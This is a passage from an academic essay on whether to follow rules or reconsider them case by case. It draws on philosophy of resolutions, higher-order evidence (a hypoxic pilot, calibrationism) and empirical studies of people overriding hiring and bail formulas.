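The captain saves effort by not reconsidering, but her judgement would be sound if she did. Holton is mainly interested in people whose judgement would be unsound. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton 2003) defines a *resolution* as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires she expects to have later. A smoker who wants to give up knows that when someone offers her a cigarette, she will think that one more would be very pleasant and can't do much harm. Temptation of this kind often changes what people judge best, so a smoker who relied on her judgement at that moment would smoke the cigarette and think she was right to.

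Holton's remedy depends on distinguishing three things a person can do with a resolution. She revises it if she changes it, reconsiders it if she suspends it and considers the question again, and merely rehearses it if she reminds herself of it, and perhaps of her reasons, while leaving it in force. Holton compares reconsidering under temptation to taking the bolts off a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. Rehearsing is like inspecting the bolts without removing them.

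Holton finds some support in the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments with young children, who could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait for an adult to return and get two. Children who could see the cookies did much worse, even when the cookies in view were the reward for waiting. Those who waited mostly distracted themselves by singing or making up games, and occasionally repeated what they were waiting for. Holton infers that seeing the cookies led the others to reconsider their decision to wait. The experiments fit this explanation but don't establish it, since seeing a cookie might simply strengthen the desire for one.

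People can't choose which thoughts occur to them, but Holton points out that they can usually refrain from a long train of thought. It is almost impossible to obey an instruction not to think of the number two, but easy to obey one not to multiply two long numbers. Similarly, the sheriff may not be able to stop the idea of framing the suspect from crossing his mind, but he can decline to estimate its expected utility, because that takes many steps.

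On this view, a resolute person doesn't act against her own judgement. According to the summary of *Rational Resolve* (2004) in Holton's *Bibliography*, her change of belief is "not actual but merely potential". She would think smoking best if she reopened the question, but she doesn't reopen it. A sheriff who likewise didn't reopen the question would never face the conflict between calculation and rule.

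One objection is that this view seems to let people acquire a good reason to do something merely by deciding to do it, which is impossible. If the smoker has resolved to give up today, she should refuse this morning's cigarette, but if she has resolved to give up next week, she may as well smoke it. Holton replies that the resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider, which is different from a reason not to smoke. He imagines a god who punishes every correct long division. It would be a kind of irrationality for people to train themselves to get the answers wrong, but they could rationally avoid doing long division. Even the reason not to reconsider doesn't always hold. Someone who resolved to go without water for two days, just to see what it felt like, would be stubborn to persist once she was desperately thirsty.

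Verbeek gives a more specific reason for deferring to an earlier decision. His Ulysses is an office worker who decides to go home to dinner, knowing that when he passes his favourite bar and his friends call out, he will prefer to join them. Ulysses accepts that his later preference might be correct, but he trusts it less than his present one. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who thinks girls are "yucky" and has noticed that older boys change their minds. Mark would be silly to resolve never to speak to girls, because he has no reason to think he will be a worse judge of them at sixteen. A past decision therefore deserves deference only if the person was a better judge when making it. The sheriff probably was a better judge when he adopted his rule, because there was no crowd outside.

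In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman (2016) doubts that resolutions work as Holton describes. Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, for example to stop smoking and not to let anything deflect that intention. Liberman argues that temptation threatens both. It makes the smoker think she has a reason to smoke, and because she can rationally smoke only if she first drops her resolution, it will also seem to her that she has an equally strong reason to drop it. Liberman suggests that people need a desire to back up the first intention, since a desire can block temptations that a second intention can't.

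A similar problem affects the sheriff's conditions for reconsidering. If his policy is to reopen the question only when many lives are at stake, he will also reopen it when he wrongly believes that they are, which is the kind of mistake that leads people to frame suspects. However, Liberman's objection concerns whether people can keep their resolutions, and it doesn't show that those who do are irrational.

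### When the agent has already reconsidered

The sheriff in the original puzzle has already done the calculation and concluded against the rule. Holton accepts that "things change" at this point, because the earlier resolution becomes one consideration among many. It may still be decisive, perhaps because breaking it would weaken the person's willpower, but it may well not be. The lecture notes state more bluntly that it is irrational to reconsider a resolution, decide that it would be rational to revise it, and then not revise it, although it isn't irrational not to reconsider it at all.

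This seems to make rationality depend on a very small difference, since two sheriffs could do the same thing in the same circumstances and only the one who had thought about it would be irrational. Holton replies that reconsidering is a complex process that nobody goes through by accident. His reply helps defend a sheriff who has only had a passing doubt, but not one who has worked out the probabilities.

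Bratman tries to go further in the 2005 paper on personal rules. Its example is someone who likes a glass of wine with dinner but can't work afterwards if she has two, so she adopts a policy of having only one. When someone offers her a second, she reconsiders and finds that she values having it, just this once, more than refusing it. Bratman thinks that the usefulness of stable plans supports a presumption in favour of her policy even after she reconsiders, as long as she doesn't distrust the way she formed it. This presumption puts the burden of proof on the case for the second glass but doesn't add a new reason to refuse. Her present preference would normally meet that burden, and Bratman says that ignoring it would be "policy worship", by analogy with Smart's rule worship.

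Bratman gives two arguments that temptation is different. The first is that the drinker knows she will regret the second glass and will be glad if she refuses it. People who plan their lives normally care how they will see things later, so the regret she expects can undermine her present preference. The second is that her policy has a better claim to represent what she wants as a person who exists over time, because it organises her evenings over months or years, while her wish for a second glass just this once affects only the present moment.

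Both arguments work much better for the wine drinker than for the sheriff. If the sheriff trusts his calculation, he expects the framing to turn out well, so he expects to be glad that he broke his rule. He will expect to regret it only if he already doubts the calculation, and then the doubt is a sufficient reason to keep the rule. He also does not have to choose between a lasting aim and a passing wish, because he adopted the rule to do as much good as possible and makes his calculation for the same purpose.

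*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests treating such a change of mind as a disagreement with one's own past judgement, an approach that suits the sheriff better. When two people disagree, each has to consider which of them is more likely to be right, and a person can do the same with an earlier self. This doesn't require the sheriff to avoid thinking, and it reaches much the same conclusion as Chappell's argument. However, the earlier sheriff knew nothing about this suspect and so had no opinion about the case. He believed that later sheriffs who thought they had found an exception would usually be wrong, and the present sheriff needs to ask whether that belief applies to him.

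Sun (2023), in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, holds instead that resolving to do something creates a reason to do it, much as promising does, so keeping a resolution can be rational even after one's judgement has changed. If so, the sheriff has another reason to keep his rule. But that reason, like the oath of office that Alexander considers, would have to outweigh whatever the sheriff thinks the framing would achieve, and a resolution made to oneself seems a weak reason to let people die in a riot.

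### Rules as mental ropes

Scott Shapiro's account has the advantage that it doesn't matter what the sheriff concludes. His doctoral thesis, *Rules and Practical Reasoning* (1996), begins with a puzzle like Alexander's, that a rule seems irrational to follow when the balance of reasons is against it and irrelevant when the balance is in its favour. Shapiro thinks that rules prevent later decisions, and that the puzzle arises because people treat them as a means of making decisions. On his account, someone who has adopted a rule is not free to choose when the occasion comes, so she isn't irrational to follow it even if following it does more harm than good.

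Shapiro also argues that rules must work this way, because people commonly adopt rules that they couldn't rationally expect to follow if they remained free to break them. Unless rules constrain them, many of these people must be acting irrationally. This argument is not very persuasive on its own, since people often make New Year's resolutions that they have no good reason to expect to keep.

Sherwin (2014), in *Legality and Rationality*, reconstructs a later version of the argument. A person can't rationally do something without a reason. When she commits herself to a plan, the reasons she weighed in choosing it are used up, and a single reason to carry out the plan replaces them. She can't then use the old reasons to justify abandoning the plan, so she can't rationally abandon it. The weak point is the claim that a commitment uses up the reasons behind it, since the sheriff can still see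 that framing the suspect might prevent a riot, and still care about preventing one.

According to a passage from Shapiro that Hurd quotes, a rule can constrain people either because they repress the reasons for disobeying or because they remain aware of those reasons but can't withstand the guilt or shame of disobeying. Hurd compares these to "mental ropes", like the real ones that tied Ulysses to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. If he could have resisted the Sirens by willpower, she says, he would hardly have needed the real ropes. People can change their circumstances so that they don't have to rely on their judgement. Hurd does this by letting someone else drive whenever possible, which stops her second-guessing red lights and speed limits. But people can't decide not to know what they know. Even if they could, Hurd would rather her children made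 their own mistakes than learned to control themselves through guilt and repression.

Hurd is right about a sheriff who has already done the calculation, because he can't will himself to forget the result. But her argument doesn't apply to Holton's resolute person, who only has to leave a calculation undone. People can also develop habits of thought over years that they couldn't adopt in a moment. A sheriff with a strong enough horror of framing people might be unable to do it, which is close to what Shapiro describes, though it would be odd to say he acquired this horror by adopting a rule.

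Verbeek objects that Shapiro explains why Ulysses can't go into the bar, when we want to know why he shouldn't. If a genuine decision removed the other options, it would be a perfect cure for weakness of will, and nobody could be at fault for failing to carry out a decision. At the end of his thesis, Shapiro allows that people may sometimes have to abandon commitments they made by adopting rules, which is hard to reconcile with their having no choice. Ferrero's (2010) account of past decisions in *Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* avoids this difficulty. On this account, a past decision normally guides people when the time comes to act, but it doesn't physically force them, and they remain in rational control of what they do.

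### Sherwin's objection

Sherwin considers Bratman's theory the most promising attempt of this kind to make rule-following rational, but thinks it fails because it neglects the rationality of belief. In her 2016 article, she assumes that a rational belief is one that fits the evidence a person has now, however useful the person's habits of belief may be in the long run. Bratman's rule-follower doesn't violate this standard directly, because she never forms a belief about whether to follow the rule this time. So the objection depends on whether the rule-follower is entitled not to form one.

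Sherwin discusses W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who doubted that his ship was seaworthy. He talked himself out of his doubts by thinking of the ship's past voyages and the goodness of God, and it sank with its passengers. Clifford blamed him for "stifling his doubts". Philosophers disagree about how general the duty to respond to evidence is. Thomas Kelly holds that anyone who comes across strong evidence that Bertrand Russell was left-handed has reason to believe it, however little they care. Richard Feldman thinks that evidence governs only the beliefs people actually form, and that whether to think about something is a practical or moral question.

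Neither position satisfies Sherwin. Nobody can draw conclusions from all the evidence they come across, but it can't be reasonable to ignore whatever evidence one chooses. She considers a duty to respond to evidence on important matters, which would cover the condition of the ship but not how many sailors were wearing blue hats. But this duty has a practical basis, so practical considerations, including the advantages of following rules without thinking, could outweigh it. She settles on a duty to respond to evidence that threatens a belief one already holds.

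Evidence that favours framing a suspect doesn't quite undermine the sheriff's belief in his rule, since he always knew that the rule would sometimes be wrong. But Sherwin says that it suggests a better belief, that he will do best to follow the rule except in his present circumstances. She extends the duty to cover cases like this, in which a person moves from a general belief to a particular one. Epistemic rationality, the rationality of belief, therefore requires the sheriff to think about the evidence and form the more specific belief, while practical rationality requires him to follow his rule without reflection.

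Sherwin doesn't think that the practical side should automatically win. The philosopher Richard Foley describes someone who can save the world from a demon by adopting a false belief, and clearly ought to adopt it. In that case the belief is only a by-product of the choice, whereas the rule-follower has to suppress beliefs about the thing she is deciding. And because people build plans on earlier plans, she may do this many times without ever checking whether her habit of not reflecting is reliable.

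The weak step is the claim about the better belief. Sherwin admits that the sheriff "may be wrong", because his evidence may be incomplete or his inferences faulty, but she counts this only against acting on the belief. On her own assumption that beliefs should fit the evidence, it ought to count against the belief as well. The sheriff's evidence includes his knowledge of how often he has been wrong in such cases. With the numbers used earlier, he should therefore believe that this case has only about a 15.5 per cent chance of being a real exception. If the stakes are equal, that belief supports following the rule, so he can reflect as much as Sherwin asks without any conflict between what he believes and what he does.

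It is also not news to him that a case looks like an exception, since he could expect when he adopted the rule that this would happen often, and usually by mistake. To form Sherwin's better belief, he would need evidence that distinguishes this case from the false alarms. If he discovered that the suspect was a volunteer in a training exercise, he would have such evidence, and it would be sensible both to believe that he should break the rule and to break it.

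Clifford's shipowner differs from the sheriff, although he also relied on a good record to dismiss evidence about the case in front of him. His ship's record gave him no reason to think that doubts like his were usually mistaken. His doubts went against his interests, whereas the sheriff's calculation favours a quick conviction that would suit him. The shipowner could also have had the ship inspected. If the sheriff had an equally good way to check his answer, he too would be wrong not to use it.

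Sherwin's worry about habits that nobody checks is more serious. A sheriff who never reconsiders his rule won't find out whether it still works. But he can review it on a quiet day, using his past cases, without reopening it while a crowd waits outside. Liberman quotes a similar suggestion from Brian Hedden, who thinks that if you usually form sensible intentions, and the urge to reconsider often comes from temptation, it is rational not to reopen a question unless you have strong evidence that this case is different. Because this justification for leaving a question closed rests on evidence, it doesn't set practical rationality against epistemic rationality.

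Sherwin could reply that the sheriff's record is evidence about the sheriff, not about the suspect. The sheriff may have read the facts correctly this time. If so, his conclusion fits the facts he has about the suspect, and it isn't obvious that he should give it up because of his mistakes in other cases.

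## Should doubt about one's own reasoning change its conclusion?

Epistemologists, who study what it is rational to believe, usually discuss this problem using a pilot instead of a sheriff. *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (Schoenfield 2018) adapts a case by Adam Elga in which Aisha, flying a small plane, wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads the dials and maps, does some complicated calculations and concludes that she does, which the readings do support. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed.

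Suppose diverting to a nearer airport is a loss of 1 unit and running out of fuel is a loss of 100. Flying on is then better only if Aisha is more than 99 per cent confident that she has enough fuel. Her calculation puts the chance at 99.5 per cent, so flying on has an expected loss of 0.5. But she also knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only 70 per cent of the time. If this lowers her confidence to 70 per cent, flying on has an expected loss of 30.

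Aisha is in fact getting plenty of oxygen and has calculated correctly, but she can't tell, because everything would seem the same to her if she were hypoxic. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* reports David Christensen's observation that someone reading the same dials from the ground would have no reason to become less confident.

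### Matching confidence to reliability

*Calibrationism* is the view that confidence in a conclusion should match the expected reliability of the reasoning that led to it. A calibrationist would tell Aisha to be about 70 per cent confident and to divert. Christensen, Elga, Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz have defended versions of it.

Schoenfield (2015) points out in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* that calibrationism needs two principles, one linking confidence to reliability and another called Independence. Independence requires Aisha to estimate her reliability without relying on the reasoning she is worried about. Otherwise she could behave like a "cocky pilot", who accepts that pilots at this altitude are often wrong but argues that she has enough fuel and concluded that she does, so she must be right this time. Pilots who have miscalculated could make the same argument.

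The best argument for calibrationism is that nobody would accept this reasoning about an instrument. If a thermometer that is right half the time reads 53 degrees, it would be absurd to argue that the temperature is 53, that the thermometer reads 53, and that it must therefore be right this time. Roger White examined this comparison in a 2009 paper, although he was challenging calibrationism.

Independence has a drawback. Aisha still has the readings, and they still support her conclusion, but Christensen accepts that someone in her position is "barred from giving a certain part of my evidence its due". He thinks this is odd but less odd than staying confident.

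Treating one's reasoning as an instrument also affects how confident one should be in its conclusion. Schoenfield's draft *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025) applies Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities, to an instrument that is equally likely to be right whatever the truth is. The result depends on how probable the conclusion was before the reading. If pilots at this altitude are right 70 per cent of the time whether or not they have enough fuel, Aisha should be 70 per cent confident that she has enough only if she thought it was 50 per cent likely before she looked at the dials. If she was already 95 per cent confident, perhaps because she filled the tanks herself, she should now be about 97.8 per cent confident, and should still divert. If she started at 99 per cent, she should now be about 99.6 per cent confident and fly on, even though she has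 little faith in her calculation.

The sheriff has the opposite problem. Real exceptions to the rule against framing people are so rare that if he matched his confidence to his 90 per cent success rate, he would frame far too many people.

### Keeping a conclusion that was correct

On the *steadfast view*, someone who reasoned correctly may keep their conclusion despite evidence that their reasoning was faulty. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Michael Titelbaum and Brian Weatherson defend versions of it. On this view, Aisha may stay 99.5 per cent confident, and with these costs she should then fly on.

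Their simplest argument is that the state of Aisha's brain makes no difference to the fuel in her tank. Lasonen-Aarnio has a more general argument, which is easiest to follow if the readings entail that there is enough fuel instead of merely making it very likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out roughly like this:

1. Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel.
2. Learning about her altitude adds to her evidence and takes nothing away, so her total evidence still entails it.
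3. People ought to believe what their evidence entails.
4. So Aisha ought to believe that she has enough fuel.

Calibrationists think Aisha ought to suspend judgement, so they seem to be telling her to break a genuine rule of rationality. They could reply that step 3 has an exception for people with reason to doubt their reasoning. Lasonen-Aarnio answers that Aisha could also get evidence that she is bad at applying the rule with the exception, which would then need an exception of its own. Ranking the rules by priority leads to the same regress. Calibrationists can stop it only by accepting some rule that a person should follow however much she doubts her ability to apply it. Lasonen-Aarnio asks why the original rule, to believe what the evidence entails, could not be such a rule.

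This argument shows that some principle must be immune to self-doubt, but principles may differ in how much they need this immunity. A hypoxic pilot will often misapply "believe what the readings support" but rarely "divert if you have had a hypoxia warning". It is reasonable to protect the principle an impaired person can still apply, even if no principle is completely safe.

A related objection is that calibrationism undermines itself. Many able philosophers reject it, so by its own standards calibrationists should perhaps be less confident in it. Elga replies that a fundamental principle about what to believe has to exempt itself. Christensen thinks people should keep following the principle even while rationally doubting it. This avoids the exemption, but it means people can rationally hold beliefs they suspect are irrational.

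### Believing what one thinks the evidence doesn't support

The same difficulty is worse for steadfast philosophers. They have to explain what Aisha should think about her own reasoning after the warning, and they disagree about the answer.

Lasonen-Aarnio and Weatherson apply each kind of evidence to its own question. The readings are about fuel, so Aisha should be confident that she has enough. The warning is about her reasoning, so she should also believe that her readings probably don't support that conclusion. This uses all her evidence, but her belief about the fuel then conflicts with her belief about what the readings support. Metacoherence, a principle Chappell borrows from Huemer, forbids this conflict.

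Horowitz objects that if Aisha may stay confident in her conclusion once, she may do so repeatedly. Suppose she does so on ten such flights. She can then conclude that she was right all ten times. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time would be right all ten times only about 3 per cent of the time, so she would have strong evidence that thin air doesn't affect her. Yet she would have got this evidence without ever checking a conclusion against the fuel left in the tank.

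Titelbaum avoids the conflict by holding that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves irrational. On his view, Aisha can't rationally believe that her readings fail to support her conclusion, because they do support it. She should believe that she has enough fuel and that her readings show it. This is coherent, but the cocky pilot believes the same about her own fuel and readings. The steadfast philosopher can say that Aisha is entitled to this belief and that a pilot who miscalculated is not. That difference is real, but neither pilot can use it to tell which of them she is.

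### Which conclusion should one calibrate?

Calibrationists need to settle what Aisha should be 70 per cent confident in. Schoenfield argues in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* that both obvious answers are bad.

If she should be 70 per cent confident in whatever she concluded, rational belief is too easy to achieve. We treat thermometers this way, and Elga seems to favour treating our own reasoning the same way. Schoenfield imagines an announcement that all talks at three o'clock on Wednesdays will be epistemology talks. She concludes that the next epistemology talk will be at three on a Wednesday, which doesn't follow. She also has an excellent record of working out when talks are. If she only has to match her confidence to that record, her belief is rational despite the simple logical mistake behind it. A sheriff with a good record could likewise be rational in framing someone on the basis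 of a terrible argument.

Calibrationists could respond that matching one's confidence to one's reliability is necessary for a rational belief but not sufficient. On that view, a pilot who misread her evidence has no rational option left. Among pilots who concluded that they had enough fuel, only those who had reasoned correctly would be rational to become less confident and divert. If the readings entail the right answer, those pilots could safely have flown on, so this kind of rationality would be of little use to a pilot who cared about her safety.

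Sliwa, Horowitz and Christensen lean towards the other answer, that Aisha should be 70 per cent confident in whatever the readings really support. On this view the readings still matter, and a bad argument no longer produces a rational belief. But the view also implies that a pilot who wrongly concluded that she had enough fuel should be 70 per cent confident that she didn't. Schoenfield thinks this is hard to motivate. The 70 per cent measures how often pilots' conclusions are right, so it is strange to apply it to a conclusion the pilot never reached. The pilot also couldn't follow this advice without already knowing what the readings support.

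A parent is 80 per cent confident that their child will win a dance competition, then learns that their estimates of this kind have always been 20 points too high. The parent can work out that the evidence supports 60 per cent. If they followed a principle of going 20 points below what the evidence supports, they would end up at 40 per cent, which is clearly too low.

Schoenfield suggests resolving the problem by treating calibrationism as a principle of reasoning, which guides a person from the conclusion she has reached to the confidence she should have in it, rather than as an account of which beliefs a body of evidence supports. We can then criticise the scheduling mistake from outside, because the evidence didn't support the conclusion, and still advise the person who made it to calibrate. This fits the sheriff's situation well, since he is deciding what to do, not evaluating somebody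 else's beliefs. The drawback is that the same belief can meet one standard and fail the other.

In a 2025 draft, Schoenfield returns to the problem and finds a further difficulty in treating one's own reasoning as an instrument. To treat her conclusion as evidence of what the dials support, Aisha must start out unsure what they support. But then, in her own view, the dials don't support much confidence either way unless they are combined with her conclusion. If she knows this, she can't sincerely conclude that the dials alone support having enough fuel, which is the conclusion she was supposed to treat as evidence.

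The draft's tentative solution is to treat Aisha's calculation as an instrument that measures what she would think after careful reflection. She can be unsure about that without being unsure about what is rational. Thin air makes her calculation a poor guide to what she would conclude with a clear head, so she returns to her starting estimate. The sheriff can likewise treat his calculation as a poor guide to what he would conclude with a month to think and no crowd outside. Schoenfield offers this solution only as a sketch, and accepting it means giving up the claim that even an ideal reasoner should respond to self-doubt in this way.

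### Plans judged by execution and by adoption

The strongest argument on each side is about accuracy. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by the square of the gap between a person's confidence and the truth, counting a true conclusion as 1 and a false one as 0. Someone who is 70 per cent confident in a conclusion then has an inaccuracy of 0.3 squared, or 0.09, if it is true, and 0.7 squared, or 0.49, if it is false.

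The table shows the average penalty for pilots with different levels of confidence in their own conclusions. The middle column is for pilots who always reach the conclusion the readings support, and the last column is for pilots who are right 70 per cent of the time.

| Confidence in one's own conclusion | Average penalty if one never misjudges the readings | Average penalty if one is right 70 per cent of the time |
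|---|---|---|
| 99.5 per cent | 0.005 | 0.297 |
| 80 per cent | 0.043 | 0.220 |
| 70 per cent | 0.092 | 0.210 |
| 50 per cent | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Schoenfield acknowledges that pilots who carry out the steadfast plan perfectly do much better than calibrated pilots. In her 2018 paper, she connects this with a result about *conditioning* that Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006. Conditioning on evidence means becoming as confident in a conclusion as one previously was on the supposition that the evidence would come in. Greaves and Wallace showed that, under certain assumptions, no other way of responding to evidence has higher expected accuracy for someone who carries it out. Before take-off, Aisha would have said that readings like these make it 99.5 per cent likely that there is enough fuel, whatever the altitude of the person reading them. So conditioning leaves her 99.5 per cent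 confident.

But a plan that would go well if carried out perfectly may go badly when a real person adopts it. Schoenfield compares a holiday on the moon with a camping trip. The moon would be more exciting, but planning to go there would probably lead to a holiday spent moping at home. Similarly, pilots who plan to be 99.5 per cent confident in whatever the readings support will end up 99.5 per cent confident in whatever they *think* the readings support, and at this altitude they are wrong three times in ten. They would do best to plan to be 70 per cent confident, and even a compromise such as 80 per cent would do worse. Schoenfield proves that matching confidence to reliability is best for any level of reliability and any "strictly proper" measure of accuracy, meaning one on which expected accuracy, calculated from any set of probabilities, is higher for that set than for any alternative.

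*Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* (2015), also by Schoenfield, introduces the two ways of judging a plan with the example of a perfectly rational agent who programs a robot. The programmer can assume that the robot will carry out its instructions, so she chooses the plan that is best to *follow*. People who can't program themselves should care which plan is best to *make*.

Rationality can still require something difficult. Schoenfield points out that a parent's wishful thinking about a child's musical talent is irrational even if the parent can't help it. Aisha is in fact unimpaired and could carry out the steadfast plan. Schoenfield objects to that plan because another one predictably leads to better results.

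The argument between calculation and rules has the same structure. Suppose the sheriff plans to frame people only when it really would do more good. If he carried this out perfectly, he would gain 20 units per 1,000 cases at equal stakes, but with his usual mistakes he loses 80. A plan never to frame anyone scores 0 in practice too, since he can carry it out even with a crowd outside. For Aisha, suppose half of 1,000 such flights have enough fuel. Pilots who acted on the calculation and never misjudged the readings would lose 750 units, because they would divert 500 times and run dry two or three times. With their actual mistakes, they would lose 15,500. If they always diverted, they would lose 1,000.

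Calculating ranks best if we judge plans by execution, and the rule ranks best if we judge them by adoption. Neither ranking settles by itself what Aisha should believe now. Topey, in *Best Laid Plans*, notes that Greaves and Wallace's result is about which plan someone should make *before* the evidence arrives. Concluding that she should then carry out the plan requires a further premise, which Topey calls Follow-Through. Schoenfield raises a similar worry. Once Aisha has settled on some degree of confidence, it will seem best to her, so she can always ask why she should care what she planned while on the ground.

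Follow-Through is a version of the transmission principle, applied to belief. If the steadfast philosopher and the calibrationist both argue from plans, both need it equally. It is plausible when the plan allowed for everything that has happened. Aisha's plan to calibrate was for flights on which a calculation seemed convincing, so the fact that this calculation seems convincing is no reason to abandon the plan.

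### Is the choice of ranking the real issue?

Topey argues that judging plans by adoption instead of execution makes no difference, as long as we consider the same kind of agent. Greaves and Wallace compared only *available* plans, meaning those an agent can expect to carry out if she commits to them, and so excluded "believe whatever is true". They counted conditioning as available because they were discussing ideal agents, who never reason badly and know that they don't. Such agents expect to do just as well by adopting a plan as by carrying it out perfectly, so both rankings favour conditioning.

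Fewer plans are available to agents who know that they make mistakes. Aisha can't count on putting 99.5 per cent confidence in what the readings support, because if she tries, she will end up putting it in whatever she concludes. She can be sure of carrying out that second plan, but the table shows that it does worse than 70 per cent confidence. Topey's general proof works the same way. Trying to carry out an unavailable plan always amounts to carrying out some available one, mistakes included, so it can never do better than the best available plan. Both rankings therefore favour calibration for Aisha if she knows she can make mistakes.

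According to Topey, the dispute is about how idealised an agent we should have in mind when we talk about rationality. This diagnosis helps because an agent who knows that he never miscalculates has no use for the sheriff's rule, and advice for such an agent can't answer a question that arises only because the sheriff does miscalculate. Topey adds that even a perfect reasoner might have misleading evidence that she was imperfect. Whether calibrating would make her less than ideally rational in some other way depends on whether the ideals of rationality can conflict.

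Isaacs and Russell look more closely at what happens when mistakes follow a pattern in their dialogue *Updating Without Evidence* (2022). One character is waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a similar-looking stranger. If it's the friend, he always recognises them. If it's a stranger, he has a 50% chance of feeling sure that it's the friend, and he can't distinguish this feeling from real recognition.

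With the measure of inaccuracy used above, he does best if he plans to be two-thirds confident that it's his friend when it is, and certain that it's a stranger when it is. This plan gives him an average penalty of 0.17. It looks backwards, because he is less confident when he has better evidence. It works because he feels sure it's his friend in three-quarters of cases and is wrong in a third of those, whereas he never mistakes his friend for a stranger. Planning to be certain when it's his friend and 50 per cent confident when it's a stranger seems more natural, since it matches how good his evidence is. But that plan gives an average penalty of 0.31, because he is certain of a falsehood whenever he mistakes a stranger for his friend.

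The sheriff's mistakes are lopsided too. In the earlier example, he was right 99.8 per cent of the time when he saw no exception, but only 15.5 per cent of the time when he saw one. He should therefore distrust his own judgement only when it goes against the rule.

Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, a draft for the Aristotelian Society, thinks conditioning is a bad plan whether we judge plans by execution or by adoption. Suppose I will buy either a red or a spotted salamander, choosing whichever one you believe I have, or tossing a coin if you have no belief. If you learn only that I bought a salamander, it seems rational to be 50 per cent confident that it is red. But a plan to be certain that it is red would be perfectly accurate whenever you carried it out, because your belief would make it true. Judging plans by execution therefore favours beliefs that don't seem rational.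 Judging them by adoption doesn't favour conditioning either, because people like Aisha will condition badly.

Horowitz concludes that conditioning is a good disposition rather than a good plan. People usually judge plans in advance and from their own point of view, whereas a theorist can judge a disposition from outside, by whether someone responds to what she has learned, and to nothing more, in a way that fits her earlier beliefs. This may well explain why conditioning is good, but it is less useful to someone choosing how to decide, because she has to look ahead from her own point of view. Horowitz accepts that anyone who thinks rationality should be something we can endorse in advance may have reason to worry about conditioning.

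Aisha also knows how often pilots at her altitude are right, which most people don't know about their own judgments. As Schoenfield notes, people's estimates of their own reliability are often imprecise, so they may have no exact figure to match. They can sometimes decide what to do without one. If Aisha started with even chances, she should divert whether pilots like her are right 70 or 95 per cent of the time, because both figures are below 99. If the stakes are equal, the sheriff only has to know whether more than half of the cases that look to him like exceptions really are exceptions.

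## Can people tell when to break a rule?

Whether the sheriff should ever override his rule depends on how many of his apparent exceptions are real. Nobody has measured this for decisions about framing someone, but psychologists and economists have measured how well people do when they overrule formulas at work, and most of the results are discouraging.

### The broken leg

In a 1954 book that compared experts with formulas, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined an equation that uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight. The equation gives a probability of 90 per cent, but then a doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with the prediction. The equation may still be very good. It leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, but when one happens it matters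 more than everything the equation includes.

Formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, even though experts can notice exceptions, such as a broken leg, that a formula leaves out. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, and the formula did at least as well in every one, although many of the formulas were far from the best possible. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were clearly better in between a third and a half of the studies, while experts were clearly better in only 6 to 16 per cent.

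Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, found the same pattern in choosing employees and students. They compared two ways of combining test scores and other information, a fixed formula and personal judgement. The formula predicted job performance more than 50 per cent better, even when the people judging knew the jobs and organisations well.

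These comparisons mostly set a person working alone against a formula working alone, so they don't settle the sheriff's question. Someone who followed the formula except when a leg was broken could in principle beat both. Meehl doubted that people would limit themselves to such clear exceptions. In 1989 he and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, wrote that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula seem to find too many exceptions, so that their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. To test this, researchers have to look at the overrides.

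### How often overriding helps

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The test was useful. Workers typically left after about three months, including several weeks of paid training, and those hired after a workplace adopted the test stayed about 25 per cent longer.

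A manager made an exception if he hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Across 91,000 hires by 445 managers after testing began, managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse workers. Those whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time, even compared with people hired by colleagues at the same workplace who had similar applicants to choose from. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

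Some applicants whom a manager had passed over were hired at the same place in a later month, so they can be compared more directly with the people chosen ahead of them. Greens who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red applicant, and yellows stayed about 12 per cent longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed only about 4 per cent longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So managers did the most harm when they went furthest against the test.

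The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, so it doesn't show that making none is best. A manager who made exceptions only in strong cases might do better than one who made none. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit discretion, especially for managers who overrule the test often, but warn that this might be a mistake for managers who have valuable information of their own.

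American bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial or keep them in jail, are a closer parallel to the sheriff. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges must by law consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. A points-based formula recommends release or detention using facts such as the defendant's age and criminal record. Across 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the city's 62 judges detained 12 per cent of the defendants the formula recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

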